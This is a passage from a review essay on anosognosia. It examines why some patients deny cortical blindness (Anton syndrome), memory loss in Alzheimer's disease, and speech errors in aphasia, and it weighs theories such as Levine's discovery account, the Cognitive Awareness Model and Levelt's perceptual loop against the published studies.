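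Other patients deny their blindness without describing anything. David Levine, the neurologist who argued that people have to infer a sensory loss, described a man who could not say how many fingers a doctor was holding up. "I can't attempt to tell how many you have," he said. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he raised his voice and repeated the claim.

Patients also blame their surroundings. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about Harpaste, a member of his household who suddenly went blind and kept asking her attendant to move her because her rooms were too dark. Nobody knows what caused her blindness, but patients with damage to the visual cortex may similarly blame the lighting after walking into furniture or a closed door (Kertesz, 2023, *Anton, Balint, Charles Bonnet, and the Others*).

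### Patients who know that they are blind

Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2024 systematic review that found only 72 published cases. This count is a poor measure of how often the syndrome occurs, because doctors publish only some of the cases they see and may miss patients who never complain about their sight. Kertesz reports that about 25% of patients with cortical blindness in one large series had the syndrome, so most patients with cortical blindness do not deny being blind.

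*Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* (Yew et al., 2014) describes a 57-year-old man whose first strokes, five years earlier, had damaged both occipital lobes and left him able to perceive only light. He did not deny that loss, but after a further stroke he developed Anton syndrome. His character before the illness is unlikely to explain the change, because it was the same both times. The new stroke may have destroyed his remaining sight, or damaged some other area that had allowed him to recognise the first loss.

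Awareness usually returns over days or weeks, and occasionally over years, according to Michel and colleagues. Patients who regain it usually keep it. In several cases, as in Ferreira's, patients became aware of their blindness as some of their sight came back. This seems odd, because they had denied the loss when it was greater.

### Disconnection from speech

An early explanation was that the stroke cuts off the visual areas from the areas that produce speech. Without visual information, the speech areas would produce invented descriptions. Anton suggested that intact parts of the brain had become disconnected from the damaged visual pathways. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić et al., 2014) gives a newer version, in which the responsible damage is more often in the white matter of the parietal lobe.

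Some patients with Anton syndrome do not act as if they know they are blind. This counts against the idea that only speech is cut off from information about the blindness, because the rest of the brain should then still have that information and the patient should act on it. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman who gave false accounts of her surroundings and also walked into objects. Michel and colleagues similarly object that patients do not express their blindness non-verbally.

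The theory also does not explain why a lack of visual information should produce a false report. In people who have lost both eyes, the speech areas receive no visual information either, yet these people can report that they are blind. A disconnection could still matter if it separated the visual areas from whatever checks them, rather than from the speech areas.

### Mental images taken for sight

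Goldenberg's group thought that their patient was seeing images from her own imagination. They could often trace what she claimed to see to a sound or a touch, which she seemed to turn into a mental picture. An older report, which Michel and colleagues quote, describes the same process in a man who believed he saw a match when he heard someone strike it or felt its warmth. On this account, the patient does have an experience of seeing but is mistaken about where the picture comes from.

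The theory requires that a person can form mental images without a working primary visual cortex, and several cases suggest that this is possible. Goldenberg's patient correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects. Chatterjee and Southwood (1995), in *Cortical blindness and visual imagery*, concluded from three cortically blind patients that people can recall visual images without this area. Bridge, Harrold and colleagues, in *Vivid visual mental imagery in the absence of the primary visual cortex*, used behavioural tests and brain scans and found vivid imagery in a nearly blind man known as SBR. His damage was confined to the grey matter of the calcarine sulcus, the fold that contains the primary visual cortex. Goldenberg's group cautioned that the small islands of cortex their patient retained may have been necessary for her images, because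 they knew of no patient who had denied blindness after unequivocally losing the whole area.

Answers to questions about colours are weak evidence of imagery, because people can answer some of these questions from general knowledge. A man who had lost all colour vision after brain damage told his examiners that he had no trouble eating colourless food: "Spinach, for example, is just green." Questions about letter shapes are harder to answer from general knowledge, and brain scans like SBR's avoid the problem.

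People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and see detailed hallucinations, often of objects or tiny people, but they know that their sight has failed. False images alone would therefore not explain why a patient with Anton syndrome denies being blind. The patient would also need a second fault, in reality monitoring, which is the ability to tell an internally generated image from something the senses have delivered. This explanation resembles the two-factor theory of denied paralysis, with the image as the misleading experience and poor reality monitoring as the reason the patient accepts it.

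The theory fits the woman with the exercise book much better than Levine's patient, who claimed to see but did not say how many fingers there were. If he had mistaken mental images for sight, he should have been able to count the fingers in the image. Her case is still not conclusive, because someone who is certain they can see might hear a match and sincerely report seeing it without having any image.

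A related proposal is that some visual processing survives without reaching consciousness and makes the patient feel sighted. Carota, Bianchini and colleagues (2013), in *The “Altitudinal Anton’s Syndrome”*, tested a 69-year-old man who was blind in the upper half of his visual field and firmly denied it. He did not respond deliberately to anything shown there, but he responded faster to a stimulus in the lower half when an identical one had first appeared in the blind half, so his brain was still processing some of what he could not report. The researchers suggest that denial of blindness may require both this hidden processing and right-hemisphere damage. Hidden processing alone cannot be enough, because people with blindsight have it but deny that they see.

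### Damage to the visual association cortex

The visual association cortex surrounds the primary visual cortex and processes its output further, for example to recognise shapes and colours. Damage to it might explain why patients do not notice their blindness. A person whose eyes fail still has a visual cortex that can register darkness in place of the expected scene. If a stroke destroys the cortex that forms this expectation, nothing registers as missing. Such a patient might not notice the absence of vision, just as people with normal sight do not see darkness behind their own heads.

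This would be a common-cause failure, like the one surgeons produced by stimulating the premotor cortex. The same arteries supply much of the primary and association cortex, so one event could remove both sight and the ability to notice its loss.

In *Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Monai, Palacino and colleagues found lesions that fit this account. They mapped the lesions of 16 patients with Anton syndrome from published reports, as in Monai's study of paralysis. These lesions covered the primary visual cortex and the visual areas around it. In the comparison patients, the damage clustered in the primary visual cortex, the white matter of the occipital lobe or both.

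The comparison group was 16 people who had lost half their visual field from damage to one side of the brain. The researchers copied each lesion to the other side to simulate damage to both hemispheres. These simulated cases can't show whether a real patient with the same damage would have noticed the blindness. Large strokes that affect both sides of the brain may also extend further into the surrounding cortex for reasons unrelated to awareness. A comparison with cortically blind patients who admit their blindness would be much stronger.

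*An Atypical Presentation of Anton Syndrome in a Patient with Preserved Cognition* takes the idea further and attributes the denial to the loss of the concept of sight. That is hard to reconcile with Goldenberg's patient, who understood questions about what things look like and answered them correctly. Her imagery is also evidence against the more modest version, because if she could still picture a letter, she probably had enough visual machinery to expect a scene when she opened her eyes. Damage to the association cortex therefore better explains patients who claim to see but describe nothing, and mistaken imagery better explains those who describe things that are not there. Michel and colleagues also divide the cases roughly this way.

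### Memory loss and confusion

The posterior cerebral arteries also supply part of the memory system, so a stroke that blinds a person can impair their memory too. The patient might forget what normal sight was like, or might forget each collision or other failure soon after it happens and so have little reason to doubt that they can see.

Forgetting does not explain why a patient denies being blind just after failing to count a doctor's fingers, though it could explain why the denial continues from one day to the next. Most patients also eventually learn that they are blind and do not start denying it again, which would be surprising if a lasting memory impairment had caused the denial.

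General confusion is harder to rule out, especially soon after a stroke. Ferreira's patient knew the month and the hospital but might still have been delirious. In a few cases, the damage is in front of the visual cortex, for example where a frontal tumour presses on the optic tract, which carries signals from the eyes. These patients tend to have prefrontal damage as well, which can impair judgement in general. Such cases suggest that blindness and poor judgement can sometimes be enough to cause the syndrome, even if the visual cortex is intact. Poor judgement may not be necessary, however, since some patients with the syndrome have had well-preserved cognition.

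### Levine's discovery theory

Levine argued that after a stroke destroys someone's vision, they have to discover the loss, because they neither see a black patch where the scene used to be nor receive a signal that vision has failed. They have to notice things going wrong, such as bumping into a door frame or missing food on one side of a plate, and infer that their sight is to blame. Someone who blames the lighting has noticed the failure but drawn the wrong conclusion. On this theory, unawareness is normal immediately after a sensory loss, and the theory has to explain why some people take so long to get past it.

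The best test of Levine's explanation is hemianopia, blindness in one half of the visual field, which usually follows a stroke on one side of the brain. Patients still see the other half and can turn their eyes and head to bring the missing half into view, so hemianopia causes fewer failures than total blindness. If Levine is right, many patients should be unaware of it but accept it once someone shows them the evidence.

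The evidence fits both predictions fairly well. Michel and colleagues list estimates of unawareness from 19% to 88%. Timing may explain part of this range, since a study that tested people within 24 hours found 62% unaware, and one that tested them within a week found 19%. The way researchers ask also matters. The review *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* reports that 16% of 479 patients in a third study did not complain of visual field loss, but patients who don't complain may still report the loss when asked. Patients with hemianopia seldom invent things in the blind half of their visual field, and they often accept the loss when a clinician maps the field by presenting lights at different positions. The researchers who found 62% unaware concluded that most of these patients had not yet discovered the deficit.

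Spatial neglect could produce the same result, and probably does in some people, because a patient who ignores the left side would not discover that they cannot see it. But Bisiach and colleagues tested 97 patients in *Unawareness of disease following lesions of the right hemisphere* (1986) and found that neglect and unawareness of visual loss could each occur without the other.

Even people with healthy brains can fail to notice a gap in their vision. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because there are no light receptors there. With both eyes open, each eye covers the other's gap. With one eye shut, people still see no hole, because the visual system fills in the gap from its surroundings. They usually discover the blind spot only through a demonstration in which a dot on a page disappears.

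This supports Levine's claim that people don't automatically notice missing input, but the parallel is only partial. The blind spot is small and has always been there, so a person has never had a fuller view to compare it with, whereas hemianopia suddenly removes half the visual field. Michel and colleagues point out that researchers have found some filling-in across the midline in hemianopia, but no evidence that the brain can fill in an entire visual field. A closer parallel is age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys central vision. In one study of 153 patients, 56% were unaware of blind areas affecting both eyes, some as wide as 30 degrees. Their vision had changed slowly enough for their expectations to adapt.

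The theory has more trouble with total blindness. A blind person fails constantly, so they should discover the blindness quickly. That may be why most people with cortical blindness know they are blind, but some fail to count the doctor's fingers and still argue that they can see. Some people with hemianopia also remain unaware of it for months despite demonstrations, so discovery must require something that these patients lack. In one study, patients unaware of their hemianopia were overconfident when solving riddles, which suggests that they need more evidence than other people to change their minds, and they may have been like that before the stroke.

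Several patients became aware of their loss as their sight improved. This is hard to explain if patients learn of the loss from their failures, because awareness should then come most easily when the loss is greatest. The man who thought of spinach as "just green" had attributed his lack of colour vision to poor lighting, and recognised the loss as colours slowly returned over two months. Michel and colleagues explain this by adding a comparator to Levine's theory. To notice the loss, the patient needs enough working visual cortex to form an expectation of normal sight, and a partial recovery restores that ability before it restores sight itself. They predict that people will detect partial deficits more readily than complete ones.

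Simpler explanations also fit the timing. Patients whose sight is improving have had longer to discover the loss, and their alertness and memory may be recovering too. The overall rates don't clearly support the prediction either. About a quarter of cortically blind patients deny a complete loss, while most estimates for hemianopia, a partial loss, are higher. Michel and colleagues could reply that hemianopia is a complete loss within the blind half of the visual field. A better test would follow cortically blind patients from the first day and check whether awareness of the loss tracks the return of vision, after allowing for time and general recovery.

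### Visual and motor unawareness compared

If each ability has its own monitor, unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis should follow damage to different systems, but if one monitor serves both, the damage should have something in common. A 2023 study in the *Annals of Neurology* tested both predictions on 267 lesions that had caused vision loss or weakness, with or without awareness of the deficit.

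The lesions were in many different places, so the researchers compared the networks those places belong to. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest. Two regions count as functionally connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together in these scans. For each lesion, the researchers identified the regions normally connected to the damaged location, then looked for connections that distinguished the lesions of unaware patients.

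| | Regions connected to the lesions of unaware patients |
|---|---|
| Loss of vision | Visual association cortex, posterior cingulate |
| Weakness | Insula, supplementary motor area, anterior cingulate |
| Both | Hippocampus, precuneus |

The first two rows support the idea of partly separate monitors. The visual network includes the association cortex implicated by one explanation of Anton syndrome, and the motor network overlaps with areas from the lesion studies of paralysis. More surprisingly, the shared network includes the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, and the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, which contributes to judgements about one's own memory. The researchers concluded that awareness of different deficits depends on a common network centred on memory.

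They did not measure connections in the patients. A lesion in a region that normally works with the hippocampus may not have disturbed the patient's hippocampus, and the maps don't show whether the patient's memory was poor. Many stroke patients are also older than typical volunteers or have earlier brain damage, as Ferreira's patient did, so their connections may have differed from the healthy pattern. Two regions can also be active together because a third drives both. Because the method uses the same healthy scans for everyone, two patients with identical lesions receive identical maps, even if only one knows about the deficit. The method can therefore show which lesion locations carry a higher risk of unawareness, but not what went wrong in a particular person.

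Even if the hippocampus is involved, several explanations could fit the result. Damage to its network might make patients forget their failures. It might also prevent them from recalling what normal sight or movement was like, which would leave a comparator with no expectation to compare against. Or, as Michel and colleagues speculate for Anton syndrome, memories might intrude as images that the patient mistakes for sight.

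Monai and colleagues compared their 16 Anton patients with 28 patients who denied paralysis, and again found damage specific to vision in one group and to movement in the other. But the overlap was different, with both groups showing disconnection in the white matter of the right temporal and parietal lobes, and in regions of both hemispheres that direct attention. This would fit a theory in which patients fail to notice the evidence rather than forget it. But the study had far fewer lesions, relied on the artificial comparison patients, and also estimated the disconnections from healthy brains. Both studies indicate that blindness and paralysis go unnoticed partly because of damage close to the brain regions that support the lost ability. To find out whether the shared problem is one of memory or attention, researchers would have to test both in patients, including those who know what they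 have lost.

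## Memory loss that the patient does not remember having

Someone who misses an appointment and then forgets missing it has no new reason to doubt their memory. Damage to memory can remove the evidence of its own effects in this way. This may be why many people with Alzheimer's disease, a progressive brain disease that usually begins in and around the hippocampus, say that their memory is fine. *Understanding illness awareness in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) gives estimates of impaired awareness ranging from 20–41% of people with mild to moderate disease to 81% of all patients. Nearly all people with Alzheimer's have lost some memory, and many of them know it, so forgetting cannot be the whole explanation.

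People judge their own memory in two ways. They judge particular memories as they use them, for example whether they would recognise a name they can't recall. They also hold a general belief about how good their memory is, which they use when a doctor asks about it or when they decide whether to write something down. Only the general belief has to be updated when their memory fails.

### Judging a single memory

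The "feeling of knowing" is the sense that one would recognise an answer one cannot recall. To test it, Shimamura and Squire (1986), in *Memory and metamemory*, asked people general-knowledge questions and had them rank the ones they could not answer by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. The participants then took a recognition test. Someone with an accurate feeling of knowing should do better on the questions they ranked highest.

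The participants included patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that follows long-term alcohol abuse and poor nutrition. The researchers compared them with patients prescribed electroconvulsive therapy, four people with amnesia from other causes, and control participants. The Korsakoff's patients ranked the questions poorly, while the other amnesic patients were as accurate as the controls. A second experiment, with sentences the participants had just learned, gave the same result.

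The review *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* reports that the Korsakoff's patients matched an amnesic comparison group on recognition, so worse memory does not explain the difference. Korsakoff's syndrome also shrinks the thalamus and the orbitofrontal cortex, at the base of the frontal lobes. Later studies found poor feeling-of-knowing judgements in people with frontal damage but no amnesia. Together, these results form a double dissociation between remembering and judging what one remembers.

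Ranking questions tests only relative accuracy, which is the ability to tell stronger memories from weaker ones. *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?* explains that researchers distinguish this from overall over- or underconfidence. A person could rank 20 unanswered questions perfectly and still think that everyone forgets that much, so the rankings do not show that the amnesic patients knew how poor their memories were.

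In early Alzheimer's disease, even these immediate judgements may suffer. *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports feeling-of-knowing scores for people whose cognitive decline was too slight to count as dementia. Those who later developed Alzheimer's disease recognised 52% of the newly learned items they had expected to recognise and 50% of those they had not, so their predictions were almost useless. For healthy controls, the figures were 74% and 30%. But the future patients could recall only about one item in 20, and scores varied widely within each group. The paper reports no significant difference between the groups in the overall measure of accuracy.

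Patients often judge their performance more accurately over a whole test. The review *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) describes people with Alzheimer's disease who misjudged individual answers but predicted their total score fairly accurately.

### The Cognitive Awareness Model

Sharon Agnew and Robin Morris proposed the Cognitive Awareness Model in 1998 to explain how a single memory lapse changes a person's general belief about their memory, and why in some people it does not. *Anosognosia in Older People with Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease* (Ansell, 2003) describes the steps.

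Suppose a woman who has always had a good memory forgets to meet a friend for lunch, and the friend rings to ask where she is. Information about the lapse goes both to a "conscious awareness system", through which she experiences it, and to a comparator, which checks it against her existing beliefs about her memory. These beliefs are in a "personal knowledge base", part of her semantic memory, which holds general facts rather than particular events. The lapse contradicts her belief that she never forgets appointments. She notices the mismatch at once, and the comparator updates the belief. When a doctor asks about her memory a month later, she can say that it has got worse even if she no longer remembers missing the lunch.

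Damage at three points in this system would produce three kinds of anosognosia.

| Type | What is damaged | Just after failing a memory test | Later | Can behaviour adapt without awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic | The link from the comparator to stored beliefs | Admits the problem | Denies it again | Yes |
| Executive | The comparator | Denies the problem | Still denies it | No |
| Primary | The conscious awareness system | Denies this and other deficits | Still denies them | Yes |

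People with mnemonic anosognosia forget that their memory fails. According to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (2026), executive anosognosia typically follows damage to the prefrontal cortex because the comparator relies on attention and on working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. Agnew and Morris placed the conscious awareness system in the parietal lobes, but Lenzoni and colleagues now attribute primary anosognosia to a breakdown in communication between brain areas.

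Alzheimer's disease tends to spread from the hippocampus to the frontal lobes and then to the parietal lobes. Ansell therefore expected mnemonic anosognosia to be most common early on, with the other types appearing later. By then, however, the damage is so widespread that a patient could have all three types, which makes the later ones hard to tell apart.

### An outdated self-image

A person who can't update their beliefs about themselves would presumably keep describing themselves as they were before the illness. In 2009, Daniel Mograbi, Richard Brown and Morris called this the "petrified self". Morris and Mograbi built the idea into a revised version of the model in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease* (2013).

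The pattern of memory loss in Alzheimer's disease makes this plausible. Patients usually remember the distant past better than recent years, and they keep general facts about their lives longer than memories of particular events. A retired accountant might know she was good with figures but not remember muddling a bill last week. Patients also tend to return to the themes of their memories when they imagine the future, which could make it harder for them to foresee how the illness will affect them.

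Lenzoni and colleagues acknowledge that "petrified" is too strong a word. In one study, people with mild dementia could still tell a coherent life story, and they were more concerned than healthy people about changes in themselves. Well-preserved old memories also don't prove that patients use them to answer questions about their present abilities. A better test is to show patients that their memory is failing and see whether they remember what they were shown.

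### Does a failed test change the patient's mind?

Ansell tested 18 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 18 healthy older adults. Each person predicted how many of 10 words they would recall, read the words aloud one at a time, predicted again, and then tried to recall them. They did this with three lists. They also answered six yes-or-no questions about their memory in daily life, such as whether they forgot where they had put things. They answered the questions before the lists, just after them and 20 minutes later.

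At first, the patients predicted that they would recall more words than they did, while the healthy group slightly underestimated their own recall. By the third list, the patients had significantly lowered their opening predictions (p = 0.03). They also reported more problems in daily life (p = 0.02), so they had applied what they learned from the word lists to their memory in general.

Ansell and Bucks (2006) concluded in the published version of the study, *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, that the patients largely kept this improvement after 20 minutes. The figures in Ansell's thesis are less clear. The patients' average prediction for their score on a fourth list fell between their first and third predictions and was not clearly different from either (p = 0.05 and p = 0.10). Their answers about daily life also fell between those they had given before the lists and just after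 them, and did not differ significantly from either (p = 0.39 and p = 0.22). The patients may have kept the improvement or already lost much of it. When asked whether their memory was as good as ever, they agreed with their relatives just after the test but had gone back to their original answers 20 minutes later.

A longer delay gave a clearer result. Stewart, McGeown and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for memory impairment in Alzheimer's disease*, asked 23 patients with mild disease and 30 healthy people to estimate their performance on a test of word pairs. The patients overestimated themselves before the test and were more accurate right after it. An hour later, they were as inaccurate as before the test, which is the pattern expected in mnemonic anosognosia.

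Some of the initial overestimation may occur simply because people tend to guess near the middle of the scale on an unfamiliar test. If two people predict that they will recall five words out of 10, the one who recalls seven seems modest and the one who recalls two seems unaware of their poor memory. A patient who has forgotten the test an hour later might make the same guess again. But a patient who knew that their memory was poor should guess below the middle, so the return to a high estimate still suggests that no lasting belief had changed.

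Other patients don't correct themselves even briefly. The review *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (2026) describes a study by Benke and Karagiannis in which almost half of the patients with mild Alzheimer's disease overestimated their memory and did not revise their judgements after direct feedback. A faulty comparator could explain this, but forgetting cannot, because the patients had just received the feedback.

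Ansell's sample seems to have included both kinds of patient. Six were unaware at first but improved after the test, and five were unaware and did not improve. On a clock-drawing test of planning, the six who improved had the best average score of any group of patients, and the five who did not had the worst. The model predicts this difference between mnemonic and executive anosognosia, but the groups were too small for a statistical test, and scores among the five varied widely.

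### Six weeks of reminders

Even if patients forget the lesson of one test within an hour, repeated lessons might build a lasting belief. Silva, Pinho and colleagues (2017), in *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease is caused by a failure to transfer*, tested this in 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease during six weeks of memory training. The researchers randomly assigned participants to do memory exercises with explicit feedback, wear an automatic camera and look through its pictures, or keep a diary. Before and after the training, all participants tried four times to learn a list of 12 words, and predicted their score before each attempt.

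Before their first attempt, the patients expected to recall about 5.1 words on average, and after the six weeks they expected 5.9. No group averaged more than 3.64 words on a first attempt. The patients kept overestimating themselves, and those who received feedback were no more accurate than the others. Recall improved in the exercise and camera groups and declined in the diary group, but first predictions rose by a similar amount in all three.

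Patients who recalled more words on the first attempt predicted that they would recall more on the second (r = 0.58). Their first predictions had almost no relation to their recall (r = 0.04), but this alone is not a sign of anosognosia, since healthy people's first predictions are also poor guides to their recall. The patients' lasting overestimate is better evidence, although the study had no healthy group for comparison.

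Silva and colleagues conclude that patients never incorporate what they learn during a test into their long-term beliefs, rather than incorporating it and later losing it. Their study cannot distinguish these possibilities because they retested patients about a week after the last training session, when a belief that had changed and then faded would have looked the same as one that had never changed. Ansell's patients changed their general descriptions of their memory for at least a few minutes, but they may have been basing their answers on a fresh memory of the word lists while their older beliefs stayed the same.

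### Amnesic people who know that their memory is poor

Ansell notes that people with pure amnesia, who have severe memory loss but few other cognitive problems, generally know that their memory is poor. If forgetting one's failures were enough to cause unawareness, they should be the least aware of all. Together with the accurate judgements of Shimamura and Squire's non-Korsakoff patients, this is the best evidence that memory damage does not by itself take away the ability to notice it.

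Such a person could rediscover their memory loss by trying to recall what they did that morning and finding nothing. This requires a working comparator and some idea of what people normally remember, but no record of earlier failures. They could also slowly learn that their memory is impaired, without remembering how they learned it. In a 1993 study, Butters, Glisky and Schacter found that repetition and over-learning could help some people with impaired memory become more self-aware. Family and doctors can also keep telling them about the memory loss.

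People with Alzheimer's disease have many of the same opportunities, so those who remain unaware probably have some further problem, perhaps damage to the comparator or to the ability to learn general facts as well as events. Agnew and Morris suggested that memory loss may maintain unawareness rather than cause it. The two-factor theory of denied paralysis has a similar form.

The contrast with amnesia may have exceptions. Lenzoni and colleagues cite a patient known as K.C., who had amnesia from hippocampal damage and whose self-image also seemed out of date, though they point to contrary evidence from people who have been amnesic since early life. A fault beyond the memory loss itself might matter in Korsakoff's patients, whose damage extends to frontal areas that help people judge their memories.

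The further problem may sometimes lie outside the brain. Relatives often take over tasks that a person with dementia finds difficult, and may not tell them the diagnosis, so the person has fewer failures to learn from. This could delay awareness, but it does not explain why patients misjudge themselves right after a test. If this were the explanation, patients should also become more aware as their problems become harder to hide, but most studies find the opposite.

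### Signs of implicit awareness

In the Cognitive Awareness Model, a signal from the comparator can influence behaviour and emotion through implicit memory even when the person cannot report it. A patient who denies any problem might start avoiding card games, or become tense when a psychologist takes out a list of words. This would resemble the implicit awareness of some patients who deny their paralysis.

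Changed predictions are weak evidence of implicit awareness, because the patients may know why they changed them. Ansell checked this by asking patients whether they had done better or worse than they expected. Their answers correlated reasonably well with the actual errors in their predictions (0.55), so much of this awareness was explicit.

Ansell also cites reports of people with anosognosia who used memory aids more after structured practice that exposed their failures. This would be a clearer sign of implicit awareness if they still denied the problem while using the aids. In a 1994 study by Edwin Weinstein and two colleagues, some people with Alzheimer's disease denied their difficulties in an interview but freely admitted them elsewhere. They may have wanted to make a good impression on a stranger, in which case their awareness was explicit all along.

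### Scoring awareness against a relative's report

Most large studies measure awareness by giving a patient and a relative the same questionnaire about the patient's abilities. The difference between their answers is the discrepancy score. If the patient reports fewer problems than the relative does, researchers count the patient as partly unaware.

The method is practical, and a relative sees the patient in far more situations than a psychologist does, but it treats the relative's answers as the truth. McGlynn and Kaszniak found in 1991 that relatives predicted patients' test scores better than the patients did, but still made considerable errors in both directions. In a 1993 study, relatives' ratings of recent memory were not significantly related to patients' scores on a verbal learning test. An exhausted carer may overstate a patient's problems, and one who can't accept the diagnosis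 may understate them. Depressed patients may also underrate themselves and so appear more aware.

Even if every relative were accurate, a rising discrepancy score would not necessarily mean that a patient's ability to monitor himself had worsened. Suppose a man rates his memory at 8 out of 10 every year, while his daughter correctly rates it at 6 one year and 3 two years later. His discrepancy score rises from 2 to 5 as his self-image becomes more outdated. If he stopped updating his beliefs about his memory before the first rating, the whole increase would come from his declining memory.

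Asking patients to predict their score on a memory test avoids the relative's bias but shares this second problem, because if a patient's guess stays the same, its error grows as recall gets worse. This may partly explain why Stewart's group found larger discrepancy scores in patients with poorer memory. Tests also measure a narrower ability, since a person may correctly predict how many words they will recall and still not realise that they keep leaving the stove on.

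Volunteers may also be unusually aware of their memory problems. Of the 45 patients whom Ansell followed up by telephone, 25 declined to take part. People who think their memory is fine have little reason to join a study of memory problems.

### Awareness over time

In long-term studies, awareness declines as Alzheimer's disease progresses. *Exploring Neural Correlates of Cognitive Awareness across the Alzheimer's Disease Continuum* (2025) followed 263 cognitively normal people, 411 with mild cognitive impairment and 111 with Alzheimer's disease over an average of about five visits. The people with Alzheimer's disease had the lowest awareness at the start, and it fell further over time. The study measured awareness with discrepancy scores, so some of this decline could reflect abilities that worsened while self-image stayed the same.

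*Association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in Alzheimer's disease dementia patients* (2025) found that 47.3% of another group of people with Alzheimer's dementia were unaware of their memory decline. The study included only patients whose classification stayed largely the same throughout the follow-up, so the figure shows that many patients remain unaware for a long time, but not how often people gain or lose awareness.

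Lack of awareness may also be an early warning of dementia. *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment* (2026), a systematic review, describes six studies that linked awareness to later dementia, though other studies found no link. In one of the six, greater unawareness was associated with higher odds of developing Alzheimer's disease within five years (odds ratio 1.64, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.5). Relatives may have noticed real decline early, and their reports alone might have predicted dementia just as well, so this result does not necessarily mean that monitoring had failed.

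*Diagnostic blind spot in clinical manifestations* (2025) followed 331 people who were at risk of Alzheimer's disease but had no cognitive impairment. Instead of relying on relatives, it compared the change in participants' memory scores over three years with the change they reported themselves. The mismatch was associated with biological markers of Alzheimer's disease and structural changes in the brain. A mismatch this early suggests that awareness can start to decline before memory loss is severe enough to explain it, although slight changes are hard to notice anyway.

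### What brain scans can distinguish

So far, brain scans offer some evidence both that unaware patients have a faulty comparator and that they cannot update their beliefs. Lenzoni and colleagues review studies that linked unawareness in Alzheimer's disease to shrinkage or reduced activity in frontal areas, especially the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Other studies found weaker communication between frontal areas and the hippocampus. One study found no relation between awareness and the thickness of the cortex.

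Weaker communication fits either explanation, since it might keep information about recent failures from reaching the comparator or keep the comparator's results from reaching memory. The hippocampus was also part of the network common to unawareness of blindness and unawareness of weakness, but those scans could not show what it contributed either.

Some patients err in the opposite direction and report more problems than their relatives do. *Functional connectivity dysregulation across the awareness continuum in Alzheimer's Disease* (Tondelli, Ballotta and colleagues, 2025) included such patients in a study of 60 people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's dementia, and examined three large brain networks across the whole range from heightened to reduced awareness. Comparing only aware and unaware patients would have hidden this group, and their excessive worry might have been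 counted as good judgement.

Andrade, Maloyan and colleagues (2025), in *The Interplay between Emotional processing and Error-monitoring as a relevant mechanism*, give memory a smaller role. They propose that unawareness arises when damage to the cingulate cortex prevents the brain from detecting errors, or when damage to emotional areas prevents a detected error from changing behaviour. If they are right, a patient could remember a missed appointment and still not treat it as a sign that anything was wrong. The brain normally produces a measurable electrical response just after an error. If a patient denied an error, a missing response would suggest that the brain had failed to detect it, and a normal response would suggest that the fault came after detection.

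## Aphasia: speech errors that the speaker does not notice

Brain damage, usually to the left hemisphere, can cause aphasia, a loss of language. Some people with aphasia speak haltingly and struggle for each word. Others speak fluently but use so many wrong or invented words that listeners can follow little of what they say. This is called jargon aphasia. Someone with jargon aphasia who is shown a picture of a cat might say "firple" and move on to the next picture. People with the condition usually monitor their errors poorly, according to Purcell and Sage (2018) in *Investigating the language, cognition and self-monitoring abilities of speakers with jargon output*.

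Researchers can observe speech monitoring as errors happen, because a speaker who notices a mistake often stops, says "no" or tries another word. *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans* (Burgess and Nozari, 2022) cites analyses of recorded speech in which speakers typically repaired 50% to 65% of their errors.

Noticing a single error is different from knowing that one has aphasia. *Anosognosia and self-correction of naming errors in aphasia*, by Dean, Della Sala and colleagues, tested awareness of having aphasia without a spoken interview. In the study, 48 people with aphasia completed a questionnaire with pictures, rating their difficulties by pointing to a scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those of relatives or professional carers and classed 11 of the 48 (23%) as unaware. Even the aware participants tried to correct only 60% of their naming errors on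 average. The unaware participants tried to correct 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The perceptual loop

In the 1980s the psycholinguist Willem Levelt proposed that speakers catch errors through a perceptual loop, in which they understand their own speech as they would anyone else's. Suppose a man means to say "cat" but says "dog". His comprehension system processes the word, and he recognises that it does not match what he meant. The loop is a kind of comparator that checks the understood word (the evidence) against the intended message (the expectation).

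Speakers can monitor themselves through an outer loop, by listening to their own voice, or through an inner loop, which sends the planned word to the comprehension system before they say it. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, defends the theory and gives several reasons to believe in inner monitoring. People sometimes interrupt themselves only 100 to 150 milliseconds after an error, too soon to have reacted to the sound. In one experiment, speakers still detected errors when noise masked their voices, and detected them faster than without it.

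If people monitor their speech by using comprehension, those who cannot understand speech should miss their own errors. The classic types of aphasia seem to fit this prediction. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but understand poorly, and they are less aware of their language problems than people with Broca's aphasia, who speak haltingly but usually understand more. People with conduction aphasia understand speech well and repeatedly try to fix their errors. On this account, a stroke that damaged both production and comprehension would cause jargon and also remove the means of noticing it.

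In *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, Nozari (2020) disputes both examples. People with Wernicke's aphasia also have more disordered production. They may say "firple" for "cat", while people with Broca's aphasia tend to make related errors such as "rat" or "dog". This could be why people with Wernicke's aphasia miss their errors. People with conduction aphasia do not always recognise the right word when they find it. One man trying to name an igloo said the word correctly and then kept trying other versions. If he had been comparing his speech with a clear idea of the right word, he should have stopped.

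### Good comprehension with poor monitoring, and the reverse

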